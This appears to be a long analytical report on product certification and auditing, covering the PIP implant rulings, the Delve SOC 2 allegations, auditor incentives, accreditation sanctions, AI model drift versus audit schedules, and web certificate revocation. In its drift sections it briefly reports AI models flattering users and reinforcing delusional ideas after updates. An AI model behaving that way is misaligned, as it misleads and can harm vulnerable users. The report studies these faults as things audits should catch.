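Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the auditors would have noticed the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required, and the EU court answered on 16 February 2017 in *Schmitt* (case C-219/15).

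The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate could remain valid. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients. Whether a patient can claim damages from a careless notified body depends on national law.

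Schmitt lost her case in Germany four months later, because the German courts saw no evidence that should have alerted TÜV Rheinland before 2010. French courts disagreed with one another about similar claims.

| Year | French court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable, and must make provisional payments of €3,000 to each of more than 1,600 women |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable, because it had met its obligations |
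| 2018 | Court of Cassation, the highest civil court | Overturned the 2015 decision and sent the case to Paris |
| 2021 | Paris appeal court | Negligent, and liable to some of the women |

The litigation continued after 2021. The women who won in Paris had waited more than a decade after the ban for a court to decide whether the certifier was at fault.

The *Schmitt* test is least effective against a company that hides things well, because the duty to investigate begins only when something looks suspicious. It is also debatable how suspicious something must look to trigger that duty. In 2000, for example, the US FDA sent PIP a warning letter about its manufacturing. The letter concerned saline implants, so it would not have revealed the wrong silicone, but a cautious auditor might have treated it as a reason to investigate further.

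The ruling interprets the old device directive and does not directly apply to the AI Act. A court might still reason the same way if Marlow, the maker of face recognition for football clubs, released a model that broke its retraining plan. Marlow's notified body would be in a weaker position if it had ignored complaints about wrongful stops than if nobody had complained.

### Audits without notice

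In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit device makers unannounced at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. At least two auditors were to spend at least a day on site and check a recently made device. They were also to compare the quantity of critical raw materials with the number of finished products, which could have exposed PIP.

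The recommendation was not binding. The Medical Device Regulation later made unannounced audits compulsory but set a lower minimum of one every five years. The notified body must keep the audit schedule secret from the maker and test a sample of devices from the production line.

Unannounced audits are less useful against a software company. PIP could not easily have moved its silicone while an auditor walked from the gate to the factory floor, but Marlow could switch to an approved model in minutes. An auditor would do better to go to a football ground and copy the model file running there. Comparing the file's cryptographic hash (a short code computed from its contents) with that of the approved model would show whether the two were identical. Annex VII of the AI Act does not require any audit to be unannounced.

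An approved model can also cause harm, which comparing hashes would not detect. The comparison shows only whether the product on sale is the one in the file, which TÜV Rheinland failed to check.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

PIP deceived its certifier, whereas in 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup, of drafting security reports that auditors then signed without checking.

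Two MIT students founded Delve in 2023. It sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits, and investors valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Many of its customers are AI companies. Most of the accusations against Delve concern SOC 2 reports, which people often call certificates although they are not.

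In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over several months. Since the report describes a past date or period, it has no current status to suspend. The firm can tell readers to stop relying on a faulty report, but otherwise the report becomes more out of date until the next one replaces it.

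Certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and follow the usual ISO cycle of surveillance, suspension and withdrawal. Accreditation bodies supervise these certifiers, while accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports review one another's work under a programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Suspending a certifier's accreditation would therefore not affect an accounting firm's SOC 2 reports, even if the certifier's customers had also bought those reports.

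### The allegations and Delve's reply

The accusations come from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a post by a former customer using a pseudonym. In December 2025, somebody emailed hundreds of Delve's customers about an exposed spreadsheet with links to draft audit reports. The post, published in March 2026, analyses 575 files from that leak, of which 494 are SOC 2 reports and 81 are ISO 27001 forms.

Delve denies the fraud. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as a software platform that issues no reports. In a later statement, chief executive Karun Kaushik attributed the leak to an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences.

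| Allegation | Delve's reply | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before they saw any evidence | Delve provides a draft, then licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report | By Delve's own account, a draft exists before the auditors test the controls |
| Hundreds of reports share the same text and test results | Customers use standard sets of controls, so overlap is normal | The leaked files are drafts, and the post compares only a few with final reports |
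| Delve supplied false evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | The documents are templates for customers to edit | Delve supplied pre-filled documents and later made its warnings about them clearer |
| Audit firms signed whatever Delve gave them | The firms are independent, accredited and widely used | Delve later said it was removing firms that did not meet its standards |

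The similarity of the reports is the easiest evidence to assess, because anyone with the files can check it. One sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. On its own this is weak evidence because, as Delve points out, companies that start from the same template will describe similar controls in the same words.

The test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver counted 259 Type II reports, and all of them state that the auditor could not test how the company deletes departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 590,000. All 259 reports also state that there were no significant changes to key staff roles, and the same word is missing from the conclusion about security incidents in every report.

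These figures suggest that somebody copied the results from a template. They do not prove that the auditors signed the drafts unchanged, because an auditor could have tested the controls and corrected the draft. DeepDelver compared a few drafts with the published versions, including one for the company Ziina, and reported that only the auditor's signature was new. If that were true of most of the reports, it would be strong evidence against the auditors, but Delve had hundreds of customers, and a few comparisons cannot show that it was.

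The writer also had reasons to be hostile. Their employer had lost deals after buying from Delve, and the post describes months of disputes with the company. But the writer also admits to accepting inaccurate policies and keeping quiet about false answers in a customer's security questionnaire, which someone would be unlikely to invent.

Delve has shifted its position somewhat. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve stopped all automation that interacted with audits, promised customers direct contact with their auditors and offered free repeat audits. This is not an admission of fraud, but it does suggest that customers had too little contact with their auditors under the old arrangement.

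### What happened to the customers' reports

There seems to be no public list of SOC 2 reports that auditors have retracted or ISO certificates that certifiers have withdrawn because of the allegations. Customers mostly had to decide for themselves what to do. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. Scape, another customer, published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) a day after learning of the post, saying that its security controls operated independently of Delve and that it was reviewing its position.

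*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, advised Delve's customers to get written confirmation that their auditors had designed and carried out their own tests. It also advised them to narrow or remove their security claims until they had checked those claims. A customer that followed this advice would in effect suspend its own report, but one that did not could keep sending the report to buyers, who might not have heard of the dispute.

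The maker of LiteLLM, a widely used software library for connecting to AI models, had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials it used to publish new versions and released two versions containing malicious code. The attack affected thousands of companies, including the recruitment company Mercor. LiteLLM's maker then left Delve and announced that it would get certified again through a competitor, according to the compliance blog compliancehub.wiki.

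Two people sued Mercor, Delve and the maker of LiteLLM in a Texas federal court. Their proposed class action alleges that Delve fabricated certifications. The court had made no finding on these claims when the blog described the case in April 2026, and the case's progress since then is unclear. Even if the claims about Delve are true, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that a proper audit would have prevented the theft, because auditors examine only samples of a company's controls, and companies with sound audit reports also lose passwords. Mercor was also not a Delve customer, so its connection to the audit was less direct.

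No auditor was publicly known to have been sanctioned over Delve's reports by late 2026. Analytics Drift reported in early April that no regulator had begun formal action. The AICPA responded in May with new guidance for the accountants who review SOC 2 work, set out in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The guidance does not name Delve or any audit firm.

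Under the guidance, a reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly fast audits, may select about five SOC 2 reports and compare them. The comparison is needed because a copied report can look reasonable when read alone. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not adapt them to each client, the work is "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality system or pay an outsider to review finished reports.

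Certifiers of AI systems could have the same problem. A reviewer who read only the ISO/IEC 42001 audit report on Tallis, the hiring software maker, might see nothing wrong with a finding that the company had tested every model before release. But if the reports on 200 other companies contained the same sentence with the same typo, the reviewer would have reason to ask for the test logs.

### The holder pays the auditor

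Tallis pays its certifier, so the certifier risks losing income if it suspends the certificate. AIUC faces the same risk. A lenient certifier keeps the fee and faces trouble only if someone discovers the failure, perhaps years later.

Tallis can also switch certifiers before its current one acts. The IAF's transfer rules let another accredited certifier take over a valid certificate, but not one it knows is suspended. The new certifier must review the last audit report and any unresolved nonconformities. This makes it harder to escape a finding already on record, but a company that expects a bad audit can transfer before the audit happens. It can also apply to the new certifier as a new client and start the certification process again.

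Price competition adds to the pressure. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 but ended up charging $6,000 for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a penetration test together. According to the post, a director of an audit firm separately offered both audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for under 20 hours of work across both audits, including travel, interviews and writing two reports.

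A platform that finds auditors for its customers can make the problem worse. An auditor who upsets the platform could lose hundreds of clients, instead of the one it would lose by upsetting Tallis. Delve says its customers could choose any auditor. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of them went to one of two firms in the six months before the post.

The strongest evidence about these incentives comes from factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their emissions. The researchers took 473 factories, left 240 under the usual system and put 233 under a new one with four changes:

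- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that let their clients pass.

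Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a factory met a limit it had exceeded. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the difference came from how the firms worked and were paid, not simply from the usual system attracting dishonest people.

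The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

AI certifiers could copy some of this more easily than the rest. A second laboratory can repeat a test of whether Tallis's assistant cancels the wrong interview, much as the engineers repeated a smoke reading. A judgment that Tallis's management system is effective is much harder to repeat, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree. Accreditation bodies do watch certifiers carry out some audits, but the auditors know they are being watched.

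Random assignment would also take away a client's power to reward good work. Tallis could not choose a certifier that understands language models, and might get one that had mostly audited warehouses. The organisation running the scheme could avoid this by drawing only from certifiers with the right expertise, if there were enough of them. In a voluntary scheme, companies that disliked their assigned certifier could still give up the certificate.

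### Sanctions against certifiers

UKAS suspends a certifier that no longer meets the rules when there is a significant probability that it is doing invalid work. A certifier can also ask to be suspended, for example because key staff have left, and UKAS can suspend one for not paying its fees. UKAS usually withdraws accreditation when a suspended certifier has not fixed its problems properly or in time. It can also do so because senior managers lack integrity.

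From January 2020 to September 2026, UKAS imposed nine total suspensions and nine total withdrawals on certification bodies, according to its published lists. Five of the suspensions came in 2026. A certifier that was suspended and then lost its accreditation can appear in both counts. In the year to September 2026, there were 39 suspensions and 20 withdrawals across all organisations. Certification bodies accounted for five of those suspensions and two of the withdrawals, and most of the rest involved laboratories and inspection bodies. These figures exclude voluntary suspensions, which UKAS lists separately.

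ANAB, the American accreditation body, gives a reason for each withdrawal. Its record for certifiers of management systems has 78 entries from January 2020 to July 2026. Some certifiers appear several times because they gave up accreditation for one standard after another.

| Reason for withdrawal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, after an acquisition | 10 |
| Voluntary, no further reason given | 62 |
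| The accreditation programme ended | 3 |
| A requirement of the certification scheme | 1 |
| End of accreditation work in Russia and Belarus | 1 |
| Financial problems and nonconformity | 1 |

Only one entry in more than six years mentions a failure to meet the rules. It concerns Graybie, a certifier that ANAB had suspended six months earlier for financial reasons. The separate record of suspensions has eight entries since 2022. Six of them were voluntary, and none lists nonconformity as the reason.

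A certifier that has stopped selling food safety audits has no reason to keep paying for that accreditation. Another might leave because it expects the accreditation body to suspend it, and both departures would be recorded as "voluntary". The figures may therefore understate how often accreditation bodies force certifiers out. UKAS and ANAB also count withdrawals differently and supervise different numbers of organisations, so nine imposed withdrawals at UKAS and one at ANAB are not evidence that British certifiers are worse.

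None of the audit firms named in the Delve post appears in ANAB's records of suspensions and withdrawals. This does not clear them, since ANAB may never have accredited them. The reasons for a British suspension would be harder to find, because confidentiality agreements prevent UKAS from explaining its suspensions.

### Certificates from a suspended certifier

If UKAS suspended the certifier of Tallis's management system in May, the certifier would have to tell Tallis and stop issuing accredited certificates. Tallis's own certificate would normally stay valid, because a UKAS sanction doesn't affect certificates issued before it unless the certifier issued them incorrectly. In that case, the certifier must contact the holders and withdraw their certificates.

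This spares companies that did nothing wrong, but it leaves the suspended certifier to find its own bad certificates. The certifier has a reason to find few, since each one could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. Under the AI Act, the notifying authority looks for them instead.

Tallis could still have a problem if its annual surveillance audit fell due in June, because the suspended certifier might be unable to do it. Tallis could wait for the suspension to end or transfer to another certifier. The IAF's rules allow up to six months to transfer from a certifier that is suspended or has lost its accreditation, or until the certificate expires if that is sooner. The new certifier would have to review Tallis's records before taking over the certificate. This might be the first time in years that anyone besides Tallis and its old certifier had read them.

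A case in Dubai affected far more holders at once. Two reporters posed as directors of a nonexistent electrical company and bought it an ISO 9001 certificate from the Bureau of Assessment Services, an accredited certifier. They published the story on 16 February. Dubai's accreditation body investigated and withdrew the certifier's accreditation 12 weeks later, on 9 May, according to Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance*.

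Some of those 1,500 companies had presumably passed real audits, but their customers could not tell which. The reporters found the fault by applying for a certificate that no honest certifier would have issued. An accreditation body could test certifiers the same way by applying in the name of an invented AI company.

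## How often AI models change, and what an audit calendar can catch

Even an honest and careful certifier can miss a fault that appears and disappears between two visits. The risk depends partly on how often the product changes. Many of the changes to Tallis's assistant come from the company that supplies its language model.

### A year of changes at OpenAI

Suppose the supplier is OpenAI. The table counts changes made between 6 November 2025 and 5 November 2026 to the models OpenAI sells to software companies. The data on shutdowns come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the data on all other changes come from its *Changelog*.

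| Change | Dates in the year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| New version under an unchanged name | 7 | The model behind the name "chat-latest", 7 October |
| Changed default setting | 4 | GPT-5.1 does not reason before answering unless the customer asks for it |
| Bug fix that could change results | 3 | Poor image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 25 September |
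| Shutdown of older models | 10 | GPT-4 and o1, scheduled for 23 October |

OpenAI launched a general-purpose model about every five weeks on average. This average leaves out a chat version of GPT-5.3 and specialised models, such as those for coding, speech and images. The launches were unevenly spaced, with a gap of 12 weeks in the winter and three in September.

An unannounced update would not appear in a changelog. The closest cases are the seven updates that OpenAI announced but released under an unchanged name. A company that requests "chat-latest" gets the new model without changing its own code. OpenAI recommends its main models rather than "chat-latest" for finished products.

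Tallis could ask for a dated version, which OpenAI does not replace with a newer one, but a three-year product certificate that named that version could easily outlast it. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, and GPT-5.2-Codex lasted six months. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews.

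People who use ChatGPT directly have less control. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026 and moved existing conversations to GPT-5.5, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). It then retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A recruiter who chose GPT-5.2 in May to summarise applications would have had to change models at least twice by the end of October.

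Changes to settings can matter too. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking in ChatGPT. It also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and restored it 25 days later. Until then, users who chose that setting got less thinking time than before, although the model's name stayed the same.

Anthropic also updates its models often. It made Claude Fable 5 available on 9 June 2026 and launched Claude Fable 5.1 12 weeks later.

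### What studies of drift have measured

Counting releases does not show how much a model's answers changed. In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. The study is now mostly of historical interest because OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October.

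The study also did not measure silent drift, because the versions it compared were explicitly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that neither this study nor several later ones states how small a change it could detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did report that the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when they asked again, so a difference of a few percentage points between versions could be chance.

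Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that providers had not announced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for each candidate. Some providers share these probabilities with customers. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token and recorded the probabilities. The probabilities vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next and flagged only very large jumps.

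Monitoring of 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025 found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, a service has a 58% chance of at least one change in the 12 months between annual audits.

The rate differed greatly between providers. The 14 services from Fireworks averaged 2.2 changes a year, while OpenAI's 19 services had none. Because the OpenAI data cover only 6.9 years across all 19 services combined, that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year.

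A flagged change may be harmless. One of those flagged was probably a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens, and the method cannot distinguish new hardware from a new model. The providers Lambda and Nebius told the researchers that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, so Tallis or its certifier could easily afford to use it as an alarm. But it works only if the provider shares the probabilities, and OpenAI does not share them for GPT-6 Astra.

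In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change in behaviour. They had another language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

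The researchers tested the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October 2025 and compared the results with those from August for the same 14 opening prompts. The model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, and about the reverse in October. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, hardly changed, which suggests that the grading did not cause the difference.

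Fourteen conversations are a small sample. OpenAI may also have intended the change, since on 3 October it announced an update to help GPT-5 Instant respond better to people in distress. Even so, a certifier that tested the model in August would have had badly outdated results by October.

Asking for a fixed version of a model does not rule out such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes tests of a model under the same fixed name in June and August 2026. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. In August, it did so in every run under the closest configuration the researchers could recover. It had also started refusing two questions about veterinary care. One measure of its behaviour halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single average score could have hidden the change.

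Smaller shifts can happen from day to day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same list of items over 25 days in autumn 2026. Scores differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. After 25 days, some chatbots' scores for presidential actions had shifted by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points, while the gap between those chatbots and others on the same day was 0.67 to 0.88 points. The approaching midterm elections may have made the scores less stable than usual.

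Users can also overlook an announced change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes running the same prediction task on GPT models for 18 months. On 20 November 2024, the typical error changed by almost half an electronvolt within a day. The paper calls the update undocumented, but OpenAI's changelog lists a new version of GPT-4o on that date. If Tallis must report changes to its certifier, someone there has to read the supplier's changelog.

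### Faults that end before the auditor arrives

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to improve its memory and its answers to science and mathematics questions. The update also made the model too agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update four days later, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

An auditor would have seen this fault only by chance. If a fault starts at a random time and lasts a few days, the chance that an audit falls within it is the fault's duration divided by the time between audits. The table treats each audit as a single day.

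| Fault | Duration | Chance with annual audits | Chance with quarterly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna understand images poorly, September 2026 | Up to 3 days | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | 4 days | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| An o4-mini update triggers more content warnings, June 2025 | Under 7 days | Under 2% | Under 8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinks too briefly, January 2026 | 25 days | 7% | 27% |

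Even an auditor who came while the fault was present would have had to test for it to find it. A security audit of GPT-4o, for example, could have missed the flattery.

OpenAI found the o4-mini fault with automated monitoring and began reversing the update in less than a week. A certifier cannot catch a fault that quickly through visits, but it can check later whether the company was monitoring its product, how quickly it noticed the fault and whether it told its customers. By then, suspending the certificate would not protect anyone from that fault, though it might be justified if the company had ignored its alarms.

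### How long a lasting fault goes unnoticed

Other faults last until someone corrects them. Suppose an update makes Tallis's assistant give the wrong closing date to applicants who write in Polish, and every later version does the same. Audits happen every T months, and each has a chance p of finding the fault.

The fault can start at any point between two audits, so the next audit is T/2 months away on average. If that audit misses the fault, Tallis's customers have to wait another T months for the next one. Something with a chance p of happening at each attempt takes 1/p attempts on average, so the fault lasts through an average of 1/p − 1 further intervals. The mean wait is therefore:

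T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

This assumes that the fault starts at a random time, that each audit has the same chance of finding it whatever happened at earlier audits, and that nobody else reports it first.

If annual audits always find the fault, the mean wait is 12 × (1 − 1/2) = 6 months. If each audit has only a 50% chance of finding it, the mean wait is 12 × (2 − 1/2) = 18 months.

Withdrawing the certificate takes even longer. Suppose the certifier gives Tallis three months to correct the fault, then suspends the certificate for six months, and finally withdraws it because Tallis has done nothing.

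| Audits | Chance that each finds the fault | Mean wait | Time to suspension | Time to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 100% | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Annual | 50% | 18 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| Annual | 25% | 42 months | 45 months | 51 months |
| Quarterly | 100% | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Quarterly | 50% | 4.5 months | 7.5 months | 13.5 months |
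| Quarterly | 25% | 10.5 months | 13.5 months | 19.5 months |

With annual audits and a 25% chance, the mean wait is longer than the three years for which many certificates are valid.

If each annual audit has a 50% chance of finding the fault, better audits can help nearly as much as more frequent ones. Raising the chance to 100% cuts the average time to find the fault by 12 months, while holding quarterly audits of the same quality cuts it by 13.5. An auditor who tests the assistant in Polish could therefore do as much as several who read the same documents each quarter.

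If quarterly audits always find the fault, the mean wait for detection is a month and a half, half the three months allowed for correction. Switching to monthly audits would save one month, while halving the correction period would save a month and a half. A scheme that already tests every quarter, as AIUC-1 does, might therefore gain more from a shorter correction period than from more frequent tests.

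The weakest assumption is that audits are independent. An auditor who missed the Polish fault because the test questions were all in English will probably miss it again next year. Suppose annual audits find half of all faults at the first attempt and can never find the other half. A randomly chosen fault still has a 50% chance of being found at its first audit, but the formula's 18 months would be wrong, because half the faults would last six months on average and the rest indefinitely, as PIP's unapproved gel might have if reports of ruptured implants had not increased. Changing the auditor or the test questions makes the audits more independent.

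A company can also lengthen the wait by timing its releases. If Tallis always released risky changes the day after an audit, the mean wait would rise to T/p, or 24 months for annual audits that each have a 50% chance of catching the change. Complaints can shorten the wait by prompting a short-notice audit.

### Nine versions between annual audits

The formula applies only to faults that carry over from one version to the next. If Tallis updated the assistant every six weeks, it would release about nine versions between annual audits, and an auditor who tested only the current version would leave about eight untested. If a fault appeared in only one of those versions, an annual audit would have a 12% chance of taking place while that version was in use. With quarterly audits, the chance would be 46%.

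Small risks also add up across releases. If each version had a 5% chance of breaking the standard, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of the nine did.

A certifier of management systems could reply that it does not need to test each version because it checks how Tallis decides which versions to release. If that process reliably stops bad versions, the ninth version should be as safe as the first. Tallis's records also remain after a version is gone, so an auditor who arrives in January can read about a fault that lasted four days in April, as long as Tallis noticed and recorded it.

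This reply explains how an annual audit can be useful for a product that changes every six weeks. But auditors look only at samples, so process audits are better at finding repeated lapses than single ones. If Tallis skipped its tests for one of nine releases and the auditor examined three at random, the chance of picking that release would be one in three. If Tallis skipped the tests for three releases, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 76%.

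They also depend on the quality of the company's tests. If none of Tallis's tests were in Polish, an auditor could find complete test reports for nine versions that all had the wrong closing dates.

### Evidence that the process works

Tallis's own test results would be a start. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh, different set. It also proposes measuring how often the old and new versions produce different types of outcome, for example when one answers a request and the other refuses it or passes it to a person. If this happened with 60 of 2,000 stored requests, the rate would be 3%, and somebody could read those 60. This measure would not detect the wrong closing dates, because both versions answer the question. Tallis would also have to check whether the answers were correct.

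*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes testing each new model against requirements written for the specific product. In a small manual trial with several Claude models, code for databases and logins stayed stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke when the model changed. An overall correctness score could have hidden these failures.

The same trial suggests that testing only at release is not enough. A database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security test the next. The supplier may have changed something, or the difference may have been ordinary variation between runs. Tallis should therefore repeat its tests on a schedule, including in weeks when it releases nothing.

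Such records show that Tallis tests its versions, but not that the versions it approves meet the standard. To check that, an independent laboratory would have to test a random sample of the approved versions. It might have to test them while they were still in use, because Tallis could not bring back a model that its supplier had shut down.

If all nine of the versions Tallis releases in a year passed, its process could still be approving bad versions up to 28% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 passes in a row, or about six and a half years of Tallis's releases. A certification scheme could get an answer sooner by testing three versions at each of 20 certified companies. That would show how well certified companies do on average, though Tallis could still be worse than the rest.

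Auditors could also test the process by giving Tallis a deliberately damaged model and seeing whether its release tests stopped it. Chauvin and colleagues evaluated their own method in a similar way, by making 58 altered versions of each of five models. If Tallis's tests let through five of 20 seriously faulty versions, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the process, even if its paperwork was complete.

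The most useful evidence would be a study comparing how often new versions from certified and uncertified companies break the standard. No such study of ISO/IEC 42001 seems to exist. Such a study would have to account for the possibility that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

A certifier can retest the product instead of relying on the process, and withdraw approval from whatever fails. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two AI agents and six colour words. The agents could rely only on words they had used consistently in a test. After one agent's use of a word changed, their disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. A retest removed that word and brought disagreement back to about 2%.

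The limit for certifying each word was 5%, so a certifier that looked only at the 4.6% average could have concluded that nothing was wrong. Testing the words separately also let the agents keep the ones that still worked, much as a certifier can reduce a certificate's scope instead of withdrawing it. Colour words are far easier to test than job interviews, but Tallis's certifier could also test booking, closing dates and salary questions separately in each language the assistant uses.

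## Short-lived certificates: website security and proposals for AI

A certifier that withdraws approval after a failed retest still has to tell the people who rely on the product. Website security has had this problem for decades, because issuers could revoke certificates but many browsers did not detect the revocations. The industry has since turned to certificates that expire sooner, and several proposals would take a similar approach to AI approvals.

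### What a website certificate attests

When an applicant opens Tallis's website, the browser checks a certificate that links the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. The issuer, called a certificate authority, must first confirm that whoever requested the certificate controls the domain. According to *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023), more than 85% of web certificates rest on this check alone. In a common version, the issuer sends a random number, Tallis's server publishes it at an address on the domain, and the issuer looks for it there. Software can do all of this without human help.

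The certificate can become wrong before it expires. Somebody may steal the key, or Tallis may give up the domain while still holding a working certificate for it. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed about 675,000 certificates that outlived their domain names. About 33,000 of them were for names that somebody had since registered again, so a previous owner might have been able to impersonate the new owner's site.

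### How browsers were meant to learn of a revocation

Industry rules require issuers to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some circumstances. An issuer must never restore a revoked certificate, and the site has to get a new one, according to *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. Website certificates therefore have no equivalent of an ISO suspension.

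Issuers first published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. The lists were large and could be out of date. One list that APNIC examined in April 2026 was valid for nine days, so a browser that kept its copy that long could miss any revocation made in the meantime.

Live queries, made through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), were meant to be quicker. The browser queried the issuer about one certificate and waited for a response. This slowed connections and revealed to the issuer which sites people visited. The responses were not fully up to date either. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, found that several popular issuers gave responses valid for about seven days.

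The greater weakness was that most browsers accepted a certificate when their query got no answer, because refusing to connect could have let a fault at one issuer block thousands of honest sites. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that browsers generally still do this. An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi in a café can therefore block the query and then use a revoked certificate. *F-PKI* (2021) quotes the Google engineer Adam Langley, who compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

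In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) measured how often revocation failed. They tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No mobile browser checked for revocation, and every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate when it could not get revocation information. Issuers had revoked more than 8% of the certificates in the study, including almost 1% of those that servers were still using.

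Chrome stopped making live revocation queries in 2012. It now relies on a short list of revocations that Google selects, which covered 0.35% of all revocations in the 2015 study. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) put the share at about 1%, or 35,000 of four million. APNIC counted only 1,081 entries in April 2026, but was not sure that its tool read the same list that Chrome uses.

Firefox now does much better by downloading a compressed list of all the revocations that issuers have published for publicly logged certificates, which it updates every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kilobytes a day, roughly a thousandth of what downloading the original lists daily would take. Since Firefox already has the list when it connects, an attacker cannot defeat the check by blocking a single query.

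Live queries about certificate status are disappearing. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, was answering about 340 billion a month at its peak in 2025, but it switched the service off that August, mainly to protect privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*).

### Letting certificates expire sooner

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum validity of website certificates from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers and all four voting browser makers were in favour, five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with time. Browsers also enforce expiry dates far more reliably than revocations. The expiry date is in the certificate, so the browser can enforce it even if its connection to the issuer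 is blocked.

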